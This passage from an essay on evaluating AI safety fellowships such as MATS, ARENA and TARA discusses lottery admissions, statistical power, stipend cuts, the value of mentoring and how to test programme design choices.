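| 40% to 60% | 95 | 380 |
| 40% to 55% | 170 | 680 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 6,120 |

ARENA has about 27 fellows in a round, so it would need seven rounds to detect a 15-point effect even if it filled every place by lottery. If MATS filled only 20 of its 120 places by lottery, from a pool of 40 applicants, it would need nine cohorts. A discontinuity design uses only people near the cutoff, and no single programme could reach the required 680 on each side within a few years.

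The programmes might manage it by pooling their applicants. 680 is about 30% of the people Żurek estimates will finish research fellowships in 2026. An evaluator could measure each applicant's distance from the cutoff of the programme they applied to, which would make different scoring systems comparable. But the programmes would first need usable cutoffs, and the result would be an average across part-time courses, research fellowships and any other programmes in the pool. As Thomas-Walters acknowledges, it would not show whether any particular programme worked.

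A programme could still learn something from a simpler comparison in one cohort, though the estimate would be imprecise. With 60 fellows and 60 near misses, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, and the chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points would be under 40%. One reader of the audit worried that people would take a non-significant difference to mean that the programme had failed, and another pointed out that it wouldn't justify that conclusion. To show that a programme makes no worthwhile difference, an evaluator would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

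### Time, mentors and slow results

Kidd opposes randomising admissions at MATS, chiefly because he expects artificial general intelligence soon. He therefore thinks that every cohort counts and that even slightly worse fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is an argument for looking back at past cohorts, which wouldn't require MATS to change its admissions.

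The loss from a lottery also depends on how many places it fills. If MATS drew lots for 20 places among 40 borderline applicants, on average half the places would go to applicants it would otherwise have turned down. If the programme would raise the chance of working in the field by 4 percentage points more for the 20 applicants MATS would have chosen than for the other 20, the lottery would lose the field 0.4 of a person per cohort, or about four people over nine cohorts. That seems a small loss for learning whether the last places are worth funding, though Kidd could reply that four researchers are too many to lose if the answer comes too late to use.

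Kidd's second objection is that mentors choose the fellows. Mentors are unpaid volunteers and harder to find than good applicants, and Kidd says the best ones want to work only with the best people. MATS can't make a mentor accept someone and would lose mentors if it tried. This rules out a lottery imposed on mentors, but not one that they help to run. A mentor with three places could fill two as usual and name two acceptable people for the third, and MATS could choose between them at random. Mentors could opt out, although the result would then apply only to those who took part.

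Kidd also says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and influential research, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. One critic replied that global health studies often follow people for three to five years. A study of past cohorts would require less waiting. By summer 2026, two years had passed since the summer 2024 cohort, so an evaluator could look up its fellows and near misses now. Thomas-Walters added that the time to a first job in the field would be a suitable measure, given MATS's emphasis on speed.

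Kidd suggested a faster alternative: a panel of experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the programme. This would help MATS compare its fellows with each other, but not with rejected applicants, who have no such project to submit. To compare the two groups, MATS would have to pay both to do the same task.

### The best fellows and the last ones in

The application rater who questioned the cutoff also thinks that a few fellows account for most of a programme's impact. If so, a near-miss study would leave out most of that impact, because nobody just below the cutoff is comparable with those fellows. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has evidence on how much the programme changes what the best fellows do.

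They also disagree about whether organisers can tell who the best fellows will be. The rater doesn't think anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted has ever ended up in the top tenth. In the ratings Chan published, one of the two people who later seemed most promising was at first rated below average. The rater had full applications and watched people during and soon after a short course, while Chan's correspondent recalled single meetings and judged careers years later. If the correspondent's experience is typical, some people who will later excel are near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. But it would still include too few founders for a comparison of their numbers to mean much.

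### Fairness, consent and honest reporting

Some readers of the audit thought a lottery would be unfair because the best applicant could lose a place through bad luck at a decisive moment in their career. Others thought it would be fair if the ranking is mostly noise and everyone knows the rules before applying. A lottery would also give reviewers less room to favour people like themselves. Another suggestion was to give unsuccessful applicants a certificate stating that they had qualified but lost the draw. That might be kind, but it would also give them a credential that employers recognise, which is part of what a fellowship provides, and so shrink the difference the study was trying to measure.

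Studying past applicants raises a problem of consent because they gave their details to apply for a place, not to take part in research on their careers. Thomas-Walters says a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that its legitimate interests justify using the data. It should also remove names before the analysis and report nothing about individuals. For future cohorts, she recommends adding a consent box to the application form. Some past applicants would not reply to a request for fresh consent, which is the same problem alumni surveys have. A consent box avoids most of this problem because applicants tick it before they know whether they have a place.

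A programme that studies its own past applicants can also choose not to publish disappointing results. One critic pointed out that MATS could give its applicant data to an AI model, run the comparison privately and publish it only if the results looked good. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing a dated plan that defines the outcomes and describes the analysis before anyone sees the data. For a study of past cohorts, outsiders would still have to trust that nobody had looked at the data before the plan was published.

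## Which design choice made the difference

Even allocating places by lottery would only measure the effect of the whole fellowship, so organisers still wouldn't know whether to spend the next grant on mentoring, stipends or a better office. The study of Start-Up Chile could separate the effect of money from the effect of training only because the training had its own cutoff, whereas most fellowships give every fellow the same package.

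The parts of a package can also depend on each other. In a hypothetical programme, mentoring alone raises a fellow's chance by 5 points, good peers alone raise it by 3, and the two together raise it by 15. Removing only the mentors would lower the chance by 12 points, and removing only the peers would lower it by 10. These losses add up to 22 points, which is more than the programme's whole effect, so there is no correct way to divide the 15 points between mentors and peers. An organiser can only ask what would happen if she changed one part and kept the rest the same.

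### Would you have come for less?

MATS paid its summer 2023 fellows $40 an hour, then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. For winter 2023–24, MATS and the organisation that funded the stipends cut the rate to $30, which 85% of the alumni would have accepted and which was still more than comparable academic programmes paid. In the 2024 alumni survey, after the cut, 30% said they would have come unpaid.

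MATS acknowledges that its alumni can't include anyone who turned it down because of the pay. People who never applied are missing too, such as parents with rent to cover or engineers who would have had to give up a large salary. A programme considering higher pay would need to hear from these people. Their views matter less for a pay cut, because someone who wouldn't come for $40 wouldn't come for $30 either. A cut puts off people who would come for $40 but not for $30, and alumni are the right people to ask about that. Going by their answers, 15% of them would have stayed away, or about nine in a cohort of 60.

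The answers may be wrong, however. Alumni already knew how much they had gained from MATS, which an applicant has to guess. Some said they had savings, other funding or a job to return to, which the next cohort may not have. One said the stipend had shown that MATS was a serious programme, so a lower rate could also put off people who would otherwise have accepted it.

MATS estimates that the stipend cut let it take about 18 more fellows. For ten 40-hour weeks, the stipend was $12,000 at the new rate and would have been $16,000 at the old one. The money that paid 63 fellows would have paid 47 at the old rate, or 16 fewer, so the estimate seems to count only stipends. If housing, meals and office space cost another $12,000 per fellow, the same total budget would have covered 54 fellows at the old rate, and the gain would be nine.

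Thomas-Walters reads the 30% as a sign of selection. If she is right, that is also an argument against the cut. A lower stipend would keep the fellows most likely to enter the field anyway and lose some who could enter it only with support. MATS would then have more fellows but make less difference to each. But people can be willing to come unpaid for other reasons. Roughly,

lowest acceptable stipend = living costs not covered by savings or free housing + value of what the fellow gives up − value she expects from the programme

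A fellow may answer zero because she is well off, has no better plans or expects to gain a lot. The survey records only the total, so it can't show which reason is most common.

Whether people accept a place at MATS would be better evidence than what they say afterwards. MATS could compare the share of offers declined before and after the cut, and ask the people who declined why. It has heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower rate. Total applications fell from 461 to 429, but the season and most of the mentors also changed.

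### What fellows valued most

In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Whether mentorship or peers ranks higher depends on the question. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to name only the most valuable part, 38% chose mentorship and about 31% chose their peers. In summer 2023, utilistrutil and colleagues found that 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the value of MATS to their mentor.

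In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They most often named better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Yet the May 2026 analysis of MATS's records concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. An organiser who read only that conclusion might spend more on networking events, which the survey figures don't support.

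Even a reliable ranking would not show where to spend more. Fellows rate everything they received from mentors, while an organiser needs to know what a little more mentoring would add. If V(h) is the value of h hours of mentoring a week, the fellow is rating V(h) and the organiser needs

V(h + 1) − V(h)

Suppose a fellow gets three hours of mentoring a week. The first hour is worth 10 units to her because it keeps her from spending a month on a dead end, the second is worth 4 and the third is worth 1, so she would rightly value mentoring at 15 units. If she valued the staff's help with programming at 3 units, she would rank mentoring far higher. But a fourth hour of mentoring might be worth less to her than a second hour of programming help.

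The 2024 survey contains one comparison closer to what an organiser needs, because it compares more mentoring with less. MATS reports that mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. But experienced mentors probably attract stronger applicants, and several of the most valued mentors worked at frontier labs, which may help a fellow's career regardless of how many hours the mentor gives.

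Organisers can pay for more coaching, but they can only give a fellow more peers by admitting more people. Doubling a cohort of 60 might not help, because each fellow may already have more peers than she can get to know. If the additional fellows were weaker, lunch conversations might also become less useful on average.

### Four changes at once

MATS lists four main changes between its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 programmes.

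| Change | Case for it | What MATS reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend cut from $40 to $30 an hour | Alumni would have come for less | About 18 more fellows |
| Research Management instead of Scholar Support, a coaching service | Mentors would know more about their fellows' progress, and a trial with one mentor had gone well | Fellows rated it 7.9 out of 10, the same as the coaching |
| Offices as well as housing at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley | Rooms suited to focused work, an event space and a library | Fellows considered the office about as important as alumni had considered earlier ones |
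| AI strategy discussions instead of Alignment 201, an introductory course | Feedback from fellows, and a course written for a wider audience | The median fellow attended four of seven, and 57% wanted fewer |

Fellows' average willingness to recommend MATS rose from 8.9 to 9.2 out of 10. There is no way to tell how much each of the four changes contributed to the rise, and one or two of them may have made the programme worse. The strategy discussions are the most likely to have done so, and MATS decided to make them opt-in the next time.

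MATS collected the most figures on Research Management. The earlier coaches did not tell mentors what fellows said to them, while research managers followed the projects more closely and reported progress to mentors. Fellows estimated that coaching gave them 658 extra productive hours in total, and that Research Management gave them about 1,200. The median fellow gained about an hour a week both times, with 8 hours in the eight-week summer programme and 10 hours in the ten-week winter one. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 30 fellows answered in summer and 57 in winter, so the total rose mainly because more people were counted.

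MATS asked fellows what size of grant they would have valued as much as the service. The average fell from $3,705 to $1,711, but the median rose from $750 to $1,000. If about 30 people answered this question in summer too, the fellow who valued the coaching at $40,000 accounts for more than half of the fall in the average. Helping mentors was a large part of the reason for the change. They valued Research Management more highly than fellows did, at a median of $3,000, but there is no earlier mentor figure to compare this with.

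MATS also rewrote the research plan assignment, basing it on a real grant application. By the end of the winter programme, far fewer fellows saw writing grant proposals as an obstacle to their careers, and MATS credited the new assignment and its accompanying workshops. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. But utilistrutil and colleagues had reported almost the same change in summer with the old assignment, from 70% unconfident to 80% confident. The new assignment was therefore probably much less effective than it looks from the winter figures alone.

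### What else had changed

The two cohorts also differed in ways other than the four changes. The research phase grew from eight weeks to ten, which could by itself have made fellows happier or their projects better. Sixteen of the 23 mentors were new. MATS held about half as many seminars and, for the first time, gave some applicants a coding test. The share of fellows who had or were pursuing a doctorate rose from 23% to 28%.

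The job market can also change between cohorts. Lack of funding became a more common obstacle during the winter programme, after becoming less common during the summer one. MATS suggests that fewer mentors hired their fellows straight after the winter programme. If so, anyone who judged the new research managers by fellows' prospects would partly be measuring how many mentors had jobs to offer. Counts of papers have a similar problem, because a cohort with a better AI coding assistant may finish more experiments than the one before it, even if the organisers change nothing.

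Opinions about a feature can also shift when the feature stays the same. ARENA ran its fifth and sixth rounds with essentially the same structure and length. The fifth cohort didn't lean either way about the course's length, but in the sixth, eight of 27 fellows said it was too short and only one said it was too long. The sixth cohort included four undergraduates, up from one in the fifth, but nobody knows whether that explains the difference. If ARENA had cut a week before the sixth round, the same answers would have looked like clear evidence that the cut was a mistake.

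### Comparing one programme with another

Some design choices hardly vary within a programme, so organisers compare their programme with someone else's. TARA teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays and says its format keeps "70%+ of the quality" of intensive residential programmes. Knowing whether that is true would be very useful, because TARA spent only A$899 per participant. Volunteers did much of the organising, and the venues in both cities were free.

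TARA and ARENA have no common measure of quality. TARA's participants gave an average of 9.4 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, while ARENA's sixth cohort rated their enjoyment at 8.9. Comparing those scores directly would put TARA's quality above ARENA's, which is hard to believe because TARA left out reinforcement learning. The participants also differ. TARA chose 21 of 46 applicants on written applications alone, while ARENA's sixth round made offers to 31 of about 280 after a coding test and interviews.

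The comparison matters much more to a funder who could pay for either programme than to a software engineer in Melbourne who can't leave her family for five weeks. Her alternative to TARA is studying alone, so TARA could be well worth running for people like her even if it had only half of ARENA's effect.

TARA also asked each participant for a bond of A$150 and returned A$165 to those who finished. Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. The bond may have kept some participants from dropping out, or it may have discouraged people who doubted they would finish from joining. Either effect would raise the completion rate, but only the first would mean the bond helped anyone learn more.

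Ryan Kidd of MATS has made a similar comparison with SPAR, which is remote and part-time and pays no stipend. He said he would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact than the average MATS fellow's, though he acknowledged there might be plenty of confounders. He is probably right about the averages. But MATS is more selective, so even a large gap would not show that stipends or full-time work were worth paying for. SPAR had also just accepted about 300 people, around three times as many as MATS, so it would achieve more in total if its effect on each participant were more than a third of MATS's.

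Many fellows also take part in more than one programme. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 29.8% of ERA's fellows and 32.3% of Talos's had done another fellowship before or after. An evaluator who compares the careers of ERA's fellows with those of another programme's fellows is therefore partly comparing the other fellowships they did.

One reader of Thomas-Walters's audit suggested assigning applicants to one programme or another at random. This would remove differences in who attends each programme, but it would only work for people willing and able to do either, which excludes the engineer in Melbourne. It would also compare the programmes as wholes, so it would show which one did more for these applicants but not whether the hours, the teachers or the city made the difference.

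### Randomising after admission

Organisers can test a design choice by selecting fellows as usual and then randomly assigning them to different versions of a programme feature. Mentors still pick the people they want, which avoids Kidd's main practical objection to a lottery for places.

ARENA could test how it pairs programming partners almost immediately. An algorithm uses fellows' daily feedback to pair them with the people they work with best, and ARENA says this has already shown benefits. Each day, ARENA could use the algorithm for a random half of the fellows and pair the rest at random. Over 20 days, each fellow would spend about ten days under each method, so ARENA could compare the same fellow's ratings under both. If a fellow's ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ARENA could detect a difference of about half a point in one round.

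The seminar format would also be easy to test. In summer 2023, MATS fellows rated 11 in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than 11 remote ones, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. utilistrutil and colleagues did not attribute all of it to the format, because the in-person speakers were those who lived nearby and fellows chose which talks to attend. MATS could ask nearby speakers to agree to either format, then toss a coin for each talk. The test would need seminars from several cohorts, since MATS held only 12 the following winter.

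Organisers can also stagger a change they intend to make for everyone. MATS tried Research Management with one mentor's fellows in autumn 2023 and made it the main form of support that winter. It could instead have randomly chosen half of the mentors to start in winter and had the other half start in summer. Some mentors had no research manager that winter, but they apparently weren't chosen at random, so a comparison with them would be weak. MATS had another opportunity to stagger a change in summer 2026, when it replaced each mentor's own review of applications with a central one, but it made the change for all mentors at once.

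A lottery works well for optional extras that are in short supply, such as coaching or a larger computing budget. As in a lottery for places, the comparison between winners and losers should include winners who never used the offer, so the measured difference will be smaller when few people take it up. In summer 2023, 49 of 60 MATS fellows used the coaching, but ten of them accounted for half the hours.

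Fellows in the same office also help each other. If one fellow has a coach and her neighbour doesn't, the neighbour may pick up the advice over lunch, and the coaching will look less useful than it is. Assigning all of a mentor's fellows to the same version reduces this problem but makes the test less precise, because fellows who share a mentor tend to have similar results. The sample has to be larger by a factor of

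1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of fellows per mentor and ρ is the correlation between the results of two fellows with the same mentor. With four fellows per mentor and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, and 60 fellows are worth about 38.

### What one cohort can detect

For two versions with n fellows each, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

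where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a rating, 1.5 points is a reasonable assumption. For a placement rate of 70%, s is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

| Fellows per version | Smallest detectable difference in a rating | Smallest detectable difference in placement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (one ARENA round) | 1.6 points | 50 percentage points |
| 60 (one MATS cohort) | 0.8 points | 23 percentage points |
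| 240 (four MATS cohorts) | 0.4 points | 12 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 6 percentage points |

The placement figures are approximate. A rise is slightly easier to detect than a fall of the same size, but with 13 fellows per version, organisers could easily miss even a rise from 70% to 100%.

Few design choices are likely to change placement by 23 points, since that would be a large effect even for an entire fellowship. The invented 8-week and 12-week programmes differed by only 2 points. Detecting that difference would require about 9,500 fellows in each programme, and MATS would need more than 50 years to enrol them all at its current size. Detecting a change in ratings requires fewer fellows, but a rise of 0.3 points, like the one that followed MATS's four changes, would still require about 390 per version.

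Organisers can make a test more sensitive without admitting more people by asking the same question before and after the fellowship and adjusting for the first answer. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.6, this reduces the smallest detectable difference with 60 fellows per version from 0.8 to about 0.6 points. Organisers should also choose the main outcome in advance, because with ten unrelated outcomes and no real effect on any of them, there is a 40% chance at least one will look statistically significant.

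An organiser also needs less proof than a journal might demand. If two versions cost the same, she may as well choose the one that did better. Suppose the true placement rates are 70% for one version and 75% for the other. In a test with 60 fellows per version, the difference usually wouldn't be statistically significant, but the better version would come out ahead about 73% of the time. That is a modest improvement on guessing, and it takes little extra work if the programme is collecting the data anyway. If one version costs much more, the organiser should want stronger evidence before choosing it.

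### Choosing what to test

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a randomised test of any of its design choices. Some of the choices below would be much harder to test than others.

| Where the evidence could come from | Design choices | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One cohort | How to pair fellows, the balance of lectures and exercises, how often staff check in | Results come quickly, and fellows can often try both versions |
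| Several cohorts or programmes | Length, stipend, research managers, fellows per mentor, remote or in-person seminars | Effects on careers are slow and probably small, or there are too few mentors or events in one cohort |
| Mostly judgement | Research areas, choice of mentors, city, emotional support | There is no agreed outcome, too little to compare, or a risk of harm |

Pairing may be the best design choice to test first, because organisers already disagree about it in practice. TARA changed partners every week and expected people to learn from working with others at different levels, but some participants felt the mismatch in skill held them back. Organisers could alternate pairs of similar and mixed skill at random and give everyone a short test at the end of each week. Ratings alone could mislead them, as the Harvard physics experiment showed.

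The effect of programme length is much harder to judge. Of the 19 people who finished TARA's 14-week programme, seven called the length about right, seven a little too long and five a little too short. TARA concluded that 14 weeks was a good length, but 12 of the 19 wanted a different one, and none of them had tried a shorter or longer version. Several programmes could each choose at random between two lengths for their next few cohorts and pool the results, but they could still detect only large effects on careers. Until then, an organiser choosing between 8 and 12 weeks has to weigh the cost of the extra month against her own view of how fellows would use it.

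A test of stipends could be more informative because it would not have to wait for fellows' careers to develop. Judging by the alumni's answers, a cut from $40 to $30 would deter 15% of fellows. About 120 offers at each rate should be enough to detect a fall of that size in the share of offers accepted. But fellows would soon discover that some colleagues were earning a third more for the same work. MATS could avoid this by randomly choosing one rate for each cohort, but it would then need several cohorts at each rate to separate the effect of pay from other changes, which would take years.

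Emotional support is poorly suited to a randomised test. MATS employs a community manager who helps fellows with conflicts and mental health problems. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow gained no productive hours from this, but the fellows together gained about 170, mostly because of a few people who had needed a lot of help. A comparison of averages could easily miss such a benefit. Some fellows who rarely used the service were also glad to know it was there. Organisers couldn't withhold that reassurance from a random half of the cohort without refusing help to someone in distress.

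Comparing fellows cannot replace judgement in choosing research areas. After winter 2023–24, MATS decided to support less work on interpretability and more on evaluations, oversight and AI governance. A critic who works in AI policy wanted it to shift much further towards governance. Randomly assigning fellows to the two fields might show which group found jobs sooner, but MATS and the critic disagreed about which jobs the world needs people to do. MATS also had less freedom than the critic supposed, because only seven of the 25 governance researchers it had approached about mentoring in its next two programmes had expressed interest.
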